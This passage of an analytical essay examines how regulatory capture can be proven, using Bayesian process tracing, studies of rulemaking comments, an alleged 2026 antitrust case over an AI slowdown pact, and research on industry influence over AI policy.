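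Carrigan thinks a better explanation is that Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted more drilling. Every law that Congress passed on the subject between 1995 and 2009 aimed mainly to encourage offshore exploration or to collect more revenue. In a 2006 act, Congress told the agency to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, close to 70 per cent of which had previously been off limits. From 1982 to 1995, the agency's staff testified at 77 congressional hearings, not counting budget hearings, and 22 of them dealt substantially with offshore regulation. From 1996 to 2009, they testified at 41, of which only one dealt substantially with offshore regulation.

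Public opinion moved the same way. In April 1990, Americans told Gallup by nearly four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. George W. Bush opened almost all federal waters to exploration in 2008, and Barack Obama announced a further expansion shortly before the spill.

This is good evidence that the agency was not defying its political superiors when it promoted drilling. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Gallup asked people to choose between growth and the environment, and someone who prefers growth may still want the government to inspect oil rigs properly. Congress may have held so few hearings on regulation because it was content, or because it wasn't paying attention. Oil companies also supported the expansion, and under Carpenter and Moss's definition an industry can capture a law as well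 as an agency. Ruling that out would require tracing how the drilling laws came about.

The charge of capture was therefore partly right. Some officials had improper relationships with the industry, and a national commission found that regulatory failures had contributed to the disaster. But the best-known evidence concerned people who did not regulate safety, and observers used it to explain a policy that had broad political support.

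### Process tracing

Process tracing is a more careful way to handle such evidence because it tests each step of an explanation against rival explanations. Heims and Moxon used it in their study of Vioxx.

How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on two probabilities: the chance of finding it if the rule was captured, and the chance of finding it if the rule was not. Write C for capture and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of capture once the evidence is known:

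P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of 400 rules were captured. Before looking at the evidence, we should therefore be 25 per cent confident that any particular rule was captured. We then learn that a company that gained from one of the rules met the responsible officials many times. Companies meet officials for all sorts of reasons, so suppose the probability of such meetings is 80 per cent for a captured rule and 60 per cent for any other. We would expect them for 80 captured rules and 180 others. Captured rules make up 31 per cent of those 260, so the meetings raise our confidence by only six percentage points.

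Suppose instead that we find an internal memo in which the company admits that a clause will do nothing for safety but will hold back its rivals, and that officials then added the clause against the advice of their staff. Such evidence would be rare even for captured rules, because companies seldom write such things down and outsiders seldom get to read them. Let the probability of finding it be 0.2 for captured rules and 0.01 for the others. We would then expect to find it for 20 captured rules and 3 others, so our confidence that the rule was captured rises to 20 out of 23, or 87 per cent.

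The memo is less likely than the meetings to turn up in a case of capture, but it is much better evidence because it almost never turns up without capture. It is more important to ask how often the same evidence would appear without capture than whether it fits a story of capture, though people who allege capture tend to ask the second question.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test in the 1990s, and researchers still use his names for them. For each test, the table starts from 25 per cent confidence and uses invented probabilities.

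| Test | Chance of the evidence if captured | Chance if not captured | Confidence if found | Confidence if looked for and not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.8 | 0.6 | 31% | 14% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 87% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 97% | 2% |

An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing one proves little. If broadcasters had captured the Radio Commission to keep out competitors, they should at least have agreed that they wanted a narrow band. They did not agree, which counts heavily against the charge. Similarly, if gifts had bought lax safety rules at the minerals agency, the people who took the gifts should have had some say over safety. A smoking gun is strong evidence when it appears, but its absence means little. In the example, failing to find the memo lowers our confidence only from 25 to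 21 per cent. A company's defenders therefore show little by pointing out that nobody has produced such a document, unless investigators have had the company's files.

Weak evidence can add up. Three independent pieces of evidence as strong as the meetings would raise our confidence from 25 to 44 per cent. But the usual pieces of evidence are not independent, because a company with a lot to gain from a rule will lobby more, hire more former officials and attend more meetings, whether or not it captures policy. Someone who counts each of these separately is largely counting how much the company has to gain several times.

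In a real case, nobody knows the probabilities, and people start with different levels of suspicion. Strong evidence makes the starting point matter less. After reading the memo, someone who began 60 per cent confident would be at 97 per cent, and someone who began at 25 would be at 87. If they learned only about the meetings, they would still be far apart, at 67 and 31 per cent. Writing the numbers down also forces people to say where they disagree, which may be about how often honest agencies hold such meetings.

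### What comments on proposed rules reveal

American agencies must publish their proposed rules and invite comment, so researchers can compare each proposal with the final version and see whose requests the agency granted. There are few other settings where they can study influence across many rules at once.

According to a research review by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. Later work with more data found that it did. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not respond the same way to other groups.

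More recent results are mixed. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time they made no accompanying change to the binding text. They often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. In Love's view, agencies discuss such comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy. Using citations to measure influence would therefore overstate the influence of well-resourced groups.

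The kind of request also matters. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a change of substance. Counting every change as a victory would again overstate what commenters achieved.

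*DOCKET* (2026) looked for borrowed language by using a language model to classify 1,000 pairings of a comment with a provision in a final rule. The agency had adopted specific phrasing from the comment in 13.8 per cent of the pairs and had dealt with the concern in its own words in another 15.8 per cent. It had rejected the suggestion in 35.4 per cent, and in the remaining 35 per cent the comment was on the same topic but showed no sign of influence. A human annotator confirmed 80 per cent of the cases of borrowed phrasing. The sample included only provisions that the agency had altered or added after its proposal, so the figures probably overstate how often comments succeed in general.

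Even borrowed phrasing does not establish capture, because a company may have suggested the words to make the text clearer or to fix an error. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Businesses can often afford to supply these, so an honest agency that followed the best evidence might side with them more often than with other commenters.

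Susan Webb Yackee's later study of the Department of Transportation shows how hard this problem is to solve. She inferred capture where an industry participated disproportionately in rulemaking over a long period and consistently got its way, at least when it seemed to be working against other political actors. Wallach objects that she doesn't say what public interest the agency was departing from. Her data would look the same if business had simply persuaded the agency with better arguments. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to judge the quality of the arguments and check whether the agency gave equally good ones the same weight when they came from people without money.

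Better measurement can solve part of this. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) argues that earlier studies measured units that were too large, because commenters usually want to change a particular obligation. Its researchers gathered 786,197 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and matched them to individual obligations, so they could compare each obligation before and after the comments arrived. This should show more accurately who gets what they ask for, but not whether they deserved to get it. Comments also leave out whatever companies told officials before the agency published a proposal, and any conversation that persuaded it not to propose a rule.

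## Is this standard of proof too strict?

If companies often influence policy in private conversations that leave no record, Carpenter and Moss's three-part test will miss much of what it is meant to find. Several scholars, including some who contributed to their book, describe kinds of influence that the test handles badly.

### Hidden intent

Requiring proof of intent lets some capture go unnoticed, and it is hard to know whether Carpenter and Moss are right that false accusations are the more common error. Re-examining a famous accusation, as Decker and Moss did with the Radio Commission, can show that it was false, but it can't reveal capture that nobody alleged. Suppose 100 of 400 rules are captured, and critics allege capture in 60 rules, of which 20 really are captured. Two-thirds of the allegations are false, so anyone who checks them will conclude that people see capture too readily.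 But the critics have missed 80 captured rules, twice the number of false allegations they made.

Some industry influence leaves almost no evidence. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears that the industry will retaliate politically or in court. If officials drop a rule because they expect a lawsuit, the company may never have had to threaten one. An investigator might find a staff memo about the risk of litigation, but an honest agency with a weak legal case would write the same memo.

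The meaning of "intent" is also unclear. Carpenter and Moss write that the industry must "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest". Read literally, this excuses executives who believe that whatever helps their company helps everyone. The third part of their test is looser, since it refers only to intent "in pursuit of this policy shift". On that reading, an accuser has to show that the company meant to bring about the change, and can argue separately that the change harmed the public.

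The looser reading of the intent requirement suits AI policy better. Some developers say they want rules because AI is dangerous, and outsiders have no good way to check whether they mean it. But proposed amendments and testimony show what change a company wanted, even if nobody there wrote down a selfish motive. This reading makes the requirement easier to meet than its critics suppose, though an accuser still needs a good argument about the public interest.

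### Influence that nobody planned

Cultural capture is influence through shared outlook, status and contacts that leads officials to sincerely see issues as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak wrote the chapter on it in Carpenter and Moss's volume, and Wallach summarises Kwak's account of how it happens. Regulators may start to identify with the people they regulate, sometimes because staff move between the agency and the industry. They may also defer to high-status executives, or give way to people they meet face to face, out of empathy or a wish to avoid conflict.

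Carpenter and Moss accept that officials may not be aware of being influenced in this way, but they hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harms the public and results from firms' deliberate efforts to shape that climate for their own benefit. Conferences that a company paid for to change how officials think could meet this standard, but officials' admiration for the company's executives could not do so by itself.

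This does define part of the problem away. Two agencies could weaken the same safety rule by the same amount, one because a company set out to win its officials over, the other because its officials picked up the company's outlook from colleagues who used to work there. The public would lose equally in both cases, yet Carpenter and Moss would call only the first agency captured. Their distinction is useful for deciding whether to blame the company, but it is a poor guide to whether the agency needs reform. Kwak recognises that what he describes may not fit their definition, but insists that it is widespread and worth studying.

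Dropping the requirement would cause other problems. Wallach objects that Kwak's account lets a critic engage with the arguments of officials who favor strict rules while treating those who favor lighter rules as victims of manipulation. The mechanisms of cultural capture are also not specific to industry. An official might just as easily defer to a famous scientist or to friends at an advocacy group, so a critic who looks for cultural capture only among opponents has assumed what they need to prove.

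Researchers could test for it more fairly by showing officials the same technical argument, telling some that it came from a prestigious company and others that it came from an obscure one, and comparing their judgments. A difference would reveal bias without requiring proof of a plan. Showing that the bias had harmed the public would be harder. Kwak himself, writing about American finance, admits that it is difficult to say whether deregulation was clearly against the public interest as people could have understood it at the time.

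Influence through money is easier to trace than influence on regulators' outlook. Wallach reports that Carpenter, in his own chapter on the US Food and Drug Administration, is sympathetic to the idea that the agency's reliance on drug company fees has let the industry shape the conversation about how to regulate drugs, leading to hurried and lax reviews. Comparing reviews from before and after the fees began could help test this, although other things will have changed too. Wallach sees a tension between the book's strict definition of capture and some looser claims in later chapters.

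### Too much information

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described another problem, information capture. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to a significant comment, so officials have to work through whatever arrives. Companies therefore have good reason to send anything that might matter and little reason to be brief. Groups with few staff cannot keep up with the volume and drop out, so officials hear mostly from one side. This can happen even if every submission is accurate and nobody has acted improperly.

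Companies gain by knowing things the regulator does not in McCarty's model, and by supplying more information than anyone else can process in Wagner's account. AI regulation seems exposed to both, since safety evaluations produce long technical reports and few outsiders have the computing power to repeat the tests.

If a company sends material in order to overwhelm officials, it has the intent that Carpenter and Moss require, but that intent would be very hard to prove because a thorough company would send the same material. If no company means to overwhelm anyone, their definition of capture does not apply. That seems acceptable, because the fault lies in the procedure, which a government can fix without accusing anybody. An agency could limit the length of submissions or pay independent experts to review them. Daniel Schwarcz, another contributor to the volume, proposes giving dedicated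 consumer advocates a part in rulemaking to offset the industry's advantage. Wallach points out that one could justify reforms like this on other grounds, such as better democratic deliberation.

### A disputed public interest

Wallach calls Carpenter and Moss's definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. He reads them as admitting in a footnote that probably no case meets the definition without controversy.

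American tobacco regulation shows how serious this difficulty is. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco under its existing powers over drugs. In the same volume, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar presents this as an agency overcoming capture and attributes the opposition to the tobacco industry's influence. Wallach replies that people had other reasons to object. Nobody could have shown that cigarettes were safe, so the law would apparently have forced them off the market, perhaps creating a black market. Every former chief counsel of the agency opposed the attempt, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency this power. If the public interest is measured by the statute's intent, as Carpenter once suggested, the agency would have done nothing wrong by leaving tobacco alone.

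During the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied for regulation by the same agency, and Congress passed it in 2009. According to Wallach, one could easily argue that the company mainly wanted to keep out new competitors. A critic could therefore blame capture both for the lack of regulation in the 1990s and for the regulation passed in 2009.

Carpenter and Moss can answer that an accuser only has to state a view of the public interest that others can dispute, so the verdict is conditional on that view. If the aim of policy is to reduce smoking, for instance, then a company that blocked an effective rule moved policy away from the public interest. Someone who rejects the aim can still accept the evidence about what the company did. This is a good answer, but where people disagree about the aim, as they do over AI, a conditional verdict may be the most anyone can reach.

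Posner goes further and wonders whether "in the interest of clarity the term regulatory capture should be retired". His reason is that the early theorists studied agencies that one could plausibly see as industry cartels, whereas most arguments today are about how strict the rules should be.

This is sensible advice for many disputes about AI. A critic who reports that a company asked for a clause, that legislators added it, and that it halved the penalty tells readers more than one who calls the law captured. But "influence" is too broad a replacement for "capture", because it also covers a company that persuades officials to correct a mistake.

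### Who could investigate?

Even if everyone agreed on the standard, someone would have to apply it, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, finds problems with nearly every candidate. Courts can judge whether an agency followed its statute, but are not well suited to deciding whether an industry's influence amounts to capture. Economists who specialise in costs and benefits are generally ill-equipped for this too. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, have the tools to trace an industry's influence, but Carpenter worries they are too busy.

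Universities increasingly depend on money from companies and government. In the Carpenter and Moss volume, the economist Luigi Zingales argues that business interests have captured his profession, because economists want the option of corporate work and need data that only companies can provide. Wallach thinks Zingales goes too far in suggesting that economists are captured if their proposals take the political process into account.

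Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has suggested an inspector general devoted to regulatory capture. Carpenter would like an executive order that sets clear criteria, perhaps an index, for reviewing agencies' decisions. An index would probably have to rely on warning signs such as frequent meetings with the industry or staff who leave to work in it. An investigator could use it to decide where to look first, but an agency could score badly without being captured.

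The most serious practical objection to the standard is that if the decisive evidence is in a company's files, the company can prevent a finding by keeping them closed. Experts also find the standard hard to keep to. In the same post, Carpenter gives American medical-device regulation as an example of weak capture without setting out the three kinds of evidence. Readers may reasonably give weight to his opinion, since he has studied the agency closely, but the post does not demonstrate that capture occurred.

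### Matching the proof to the decision

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to make practical judgments from inconclusive data. How much evidence they need should depend on what they plan to do with it.

Let p be the probability that a rule is captured, G the public's gain from acting if it is, and L the public's loss from acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain, p × G, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p) × L. Rearranged, this gives

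p > L ÷ (L + G)

The first case is repeal. The hypothetical rule used earlier to explain strong and weak capture benefited the public by 40 without capture and harmed it by 10 under strong capture. Repealing it gains 10 if the capture is strong and loses 40 if there is none, so the probability of strong capture would have to exceed 40 ÷ 50, or 80 per cent. If the only alternative to strong capture is weak capture, repeal risks losing 25, and the threshold is still 71 per cent. The incriminating memo in the earlier example raised confidence to 87 per cent, but that was the probability of either weak or strong capture, so the memo might not justify repeal.

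Now suppose that officials must publish their meetings with companies. This costs 1 for each rule and saves the public 5 if the rule would otherwise be captured. The result is a net gain of 4 for those rules and a loss of 1 for all others, so the threshold is a 20 per cent probability of capture. If a quarter of all rules are captured, as in the earlier example, the requirement is worth applying to every rule, even without evidence about any particular one.

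These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why a judge must withdraw from a case in which she has a financial interest, even if nobody has shown that she would be biased. A risk of capture is enough to justify rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest. Such rules also have drawbacks. A stricter one would have deprived the British drug committee of Professor Langman's expertise when it discussed Vioxx. A government would need better evidence of harm to bar everyone with industry ties from advising on AI than to require them to declare those ties.

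Like repeal, a public accusation against a named company calls for strong evidence, because a false accusation harms the company and because other companies may become more reluctant to give regulators honest information. A legislator deciding how to vote on a bill may not need to know whether industry has captured the policy, because she can ask what the bill would do.

### How antitrust courts handle a similar problem

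Antitrust courts have long had to decide when companies that act alike are acting together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. But rivals often behave alike without any agreement. For example, two gas stations may both raise their prices because oil has become more expensive. Parallel conduct alone therefore does not prove a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that the customers had not alleged enough to suggest an agreement, since each company had its own reasons not to enter the others' territories.

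The Court required facts that made an agreement plausible, but meeting that standard only allows a lawsuit to proceed. Plaintiffs who get past this stage can demand the companies' internal documents, and at trial they must show that an agreement was more likely than not. In a criminal antitrust case, prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The required proof rises with the consequences, and plaintiffs get legal powers to look for it that people who allege capture usually lack.

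Courts also largely protect companies that petition the government together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from campaigning for laws that would harm trucking, even if they wanted to destroy their competitors. The main exception is sham petitioning, in which a company uses the process itself to harass a rival and does not care about the result. The law protects petitioning because a government needs to hear what people want, including selfish people. Lobbying can therefore be legal and still lead to capture.

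### The 2026 lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging frontier developers to coordinate limits on how fast they improve their models. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that it would help if the government mediated such talks or at least enabled them, which would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

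Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, so subscribers will pay the same price for products that improve less than they would have under competition (Steve Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They concede that no product yet shows this effect. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. No court had tested the allegations or certified a class, and the first case conference was set for 23 December.

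The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that they cite no internal documents and do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They may not need to allege that, because sincere concern for safety does not excuse every agreement between competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from unsafe work.

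The plaintiffs do need to prove an agreement, and the evidence differs from company to company. Musk replied to the essay, "Dario is right," which expresses agreement with an opinion but doesn't promise to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and, according to the plaintiffs, committed his company to the first step of Amodei's plan. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Records of those meetings would be much better evidence than the public posts, since they could show whether the companies discussed safety methods or release dates.

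The plaintiffs also treat the waiver request as a sign of guilt. In their view, it shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption shows that they intended to go ahead regardless. Both are weak evidence, because a company that planned only lawful safety talks might well ask for a waiver to be on the safe side, or might decline to wait for one because it thought existing law already allowed the talks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

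The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption, as Fortune reports. They also do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Others have attacked the request itself. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

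A waiver alone would give the leading developers little protection from competition, because if they agreed to slow down, rivals outside the agreement could catch up. The combination of a waiver and regulation that Ferguson described is more suspicious, because regulation could hold back the outsiders while the leaders coordinated. But a developer that feared rapid progress would want the same combination, so asking for both does little to show which motive a developer has.

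The request cannot yet count as capture under the three-part test, because policy had not shifted when the plaintiffs sued. Congress had passed no exemption and no agency had issued a waiver. At most the companies had attempted capture, and showing even that would require an argument that the waiver would harm the public. That argument would depend heavily on the waiver's scope. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, whereas Law360 describes companies seeking a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

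Officials answering the request for a waiver do not need to establish anyone's motive. Competitors who meet in private may be tempted to discuss prices and release dates, whatever their reason for meeting, and that risk justifies attaching conditions to the waiver. It could list the permitted topics, require a government lawyer to attend the meetings, and expire after a year unless Congress renewed it.

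## What have studies of capture in AI policy found?

The request for an antitrust waiver was at most an attempt at capture. Writers on AI policy often blur the lines between vulnerability to capture, attempted capture and successful capture. Policy is vulnerable when conditions would make capture easy, for instance when officials depend on companies for technical knowledge. A company attempts capture when it tries to move policy in a direction that would harm the public. An attempt meets the three-part test only if it succeeds, meaning that policy moves in that direction at least partly because of what the company did.

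The few studies so far have mostly gathered evidence that AI policy is vulnerable to capture and that companies try to influence it. Capture can still be unlikely when both are true. Suppose that 100 rules are vulnerable, that companies try to capture 60 of them, and that they succeed with 15. The chance that a company captured a given rule is then 15 per cent if we know only that the rule is vulnerable, and 25 per cent if we also know that a company tried. Nobody knows the real proportions for AI.

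### Why AI policy might be vulnerable

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues for caution about safety rules because he sees enormous potential for capture in AI. He uses "capture" to mean that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites him for three features that make AI and other high-tech industries especially susceptible: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

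Each feature could help an industry. When the technology changes every few months, officials' knowledge goes out of date and they have to keep asking the people who build it. Those people can choose what to tell officials, the advantage McCarty modelled. A handful of rich companies can also organise more easily than the scattered public that Stigler described.

But almost every AI rule has these features, so they cannot help identify the captured ones. They also don't show whether a rule is too weak or too strict. An official who understands little about AI might let a company talk her out of a useful safety test, or into a needless one that only the company's rivals would struggle to pass. She might also become alarmed and regulate more strictly than any company wanted. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn for help to dominant companies, which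 have a stake in the answer. That is a good reason to check the companies' advice, though some of it will be correct.

### Interviews with policy experts

Most information about industry influence is not public, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked people in a position to observe it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, one with a group, about American policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, to academics and other researchers, and to people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they do not require intent.

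They first asked what goals AI regulation should serve, and the experts named 14.

| Goal of AI regulation | Interviews in which experts named it |
|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 15 |
| Beneficial use | 7 |
| Community empowerment | 4 |
| Transparency | 4 |
| Accountability | 3 |
| Fairness and equity | 3 |
| Innovation | 3 |
| Resilience | 3 |
| Protecting rights | 3 |
| Competitiveness | 2 |
| Economic security | 1 |
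| Legal certainty | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 |
| Security | 1 |

An expert who did not mention privacy may still care about it, so the low numbers do not measure disagreement. But the list shows how hard it is to meet the first part of the three-part test. Almost everyone wanted to prevent harm, but people could use that goal to defend a ban on the largest models, a yearly audit or a simple liability rule. The more specific goals can conflict. A law that made developers publish details of how their models work would increase transparency but might make the models easier to steal or misuse. If a company weakened such a law, whether that counted as capture would depend on which goal one put first.

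Most of the experts worried that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One thought developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not commercialised their products. That reason has weakened since early 2024, because the leading developers now have large businesses to protect. The other doubter thought such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

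Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured, but many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues also caution against concluding that US policy was captured. At the time, neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so nobody could yet judge how well officials would apply them.

The interviewers then showed experts a table of 15 ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. They chose agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Advocacy covers lobbying, private meetings and similar contacts. Academic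 capture is influence over researchers, who may depend on companies for money or computing power and may later advise officials. Information management means sharing facts selectively or withholding them.

These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much influence companies gain through it. Showing people a list may also prompt them to name items they would not have thought of. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews contain no inside account of what those companies intended. Some interviewees work for groups that compete with companies for officials' attention, so they have a stake of their own.

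One example from the interviews could be either capture or expert advice. Companies have helped pay for congressional staff with technical backgrounds, and the former staffer said offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. These staff may bring the industry's outlook with them, or they may understand the technology well enough to see that some proposals would not work. Researchers could test this by comparing them with equally qualified staff paid by universities or the government. If both groups became skeptical of the same proposals, expertise would be the better explanation.

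The academic examples are ambiguous too. The same former staffer pointed out that a company can support researchers who already agree with it instead of paying anyone to change their mind. The researchers then say only what they believe, but officials may hear more from their side of the debate than they otherwise would.

The study is most useful for the third part of the test, because it shows an investigator which kinds of industry action to look for. It does not follow any rule from first draft to final text, so it cannot establish that policy shifted or that a company caused the shift. Most of the experts in the study doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence, whereas the last section's hypothetical calculation assumed that publishing officials' meetings with companies would prevent a good deal of harm. Wei and colleagues place more emphasis on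 using non-industry funding to build technical expertise in government and civil society.

### Safety techniques as legal arguments

Some experts told Wei and colleagues that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. The researchers add that this is not always harmful, since self-regulation can be beneficial.

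Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that privacy technologies, measures against bias, evaluations and alignment techniques have an "ulterior function" of influencing the law. Their examples include encryption, synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones) and federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting the raw data in one place. Tran and colleagues conclude from their work that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies.

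Suppose a company trains a medical model on synthetic patient records, then tells a regulator that privacy law need not apply because the training data contained no real patients. The regulator has a good reason to grant the exemption if nobody can identify real patients from the synthetic records. If outsiders can identify them, the company has gained an exemption without protecting anyone's privacy. Because the company benefits either way, its benefit doesn't show whether the public lost, but testing whether the records reveal real patients' identities could.

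Saying that a safety technique has a legal "function" is also a weaker claim than saying the company intended it to have one. A company may develop encryption to protect its users and discover later that it makes a good legal argument. Inferring the technique's purpose from its usefulness in court would be reasoning from effects, as Stigler did. Internal documents from when the company chose the technique would be better evidence, as would signs that it dropped the technique once the legal threat had passed. Even then, to show capture, an accuser would need to find a regulator who changed course because of the argument.

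### Counting mechanisms in the news

The largest number in this literature comes from Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, who identified 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. They began with a group of seven experts who met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From these discussions, and from earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and drugs, they drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

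- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own a stake in a company they regulate
- market influence, such as setting standards in a consortium that leaves out other interested groups
- "elusion of law", such as disregarding existing laws or retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research, exaggerating what a technology can do, or playing down its risks

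The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that the experts had collected specifically because they were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. A search for these reports returned more than 24,000 results. The researchers filtered them by keywords in the titles, then by hand for relevance and credibility, and sampled from the 181 that remained.

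Two members of the team read each article separately. They marked any mechanism they found, copied out the supporting passage, and noted arguments that seemed to justify it. They then compared labels and discussed the differences, dropping a label if either still thought the evidence insufficient. An instance is therefore a mechanism that two researchers agreed they could see in one article. A single act can produce more than one instance, and the number of instances doesn't measure how many decisions companies changed.

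Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. Discussion removed some clear mistakes. For example, one reader had labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defense start-up as economic coercion of a government, and the team dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. But so much initial disagreement suggests that a different team using the same list might arrive at a rather different total.

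Lobbying also appeared far more often in the experts' collection, at 40 per cent of articles, than in the Reuters sample, at 3 per cent. The revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry, appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage, although neither set includes lobbying that no reporter learns about.

The most serious findings include four cases, two American and two British, in which public officials held a stake in a company while in office. A government can reasonably forbid this, as it can for judges, without proving that the official favored the company.

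Birhane and colleagues refer to both regulatory capture and "government complicity" in their title, and they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. They also state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that their results do not address whether the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. This more limited description of the study is the accurate one. Readers of the public summary, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, could easily miss these limits, because it reports "249 cases fitting capture patterns". The summary also describes all 100 articles as published around the four political events, although the team selected only the Reuters articles that way.

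The call for an emergency response might still be right, since some responses can be justified without proof of capture. Some measures the researchers suggest, such as declarations of conflicts of interest in rulemaking, need much less proof than the word "emergency" implies.

### Should legal disputes and public arguments count?

A large share of the 249 instances would not normally be called capture. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common category was elusion of law, which includes outright violations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law, as well as contentious readings of those laws. In two disagreements about copyright and privacy cases, both readers recorded that a company had disregarded the law, but one also added a label for misinterpreting the law because the company publicly maintained that it had complied.

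Birhane and colleagues count such conduct because repeated violations cast doubt on enforcement. If companies keep breaking a rule and nothing happens, their practice may in effect replace the statute. This worry is reasonable, and the pattern resembles corrosive capture. But whether violations indicate capture depends on what the regulator did and why. A violation that leads to a heavy fine is, if anything, evidence against capture. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that such violations had sometimes gone on for ten years because enforcers did not understand the technology and lacked the capacity to act. On this account, the regulators failed without being captured.

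Contested readings of the law are even weaker evidence of capture. Companies, their customers and their rivals all argue for the interpretation that suits them, and courts exist partly to choose between these interpretations. If a court later accepts a company's reading of copyright law, the company did not misinterpret it. Such a dispute would be relevant to capture if, for example, an agency adopted the company's reading against the advice of its own lawyers.

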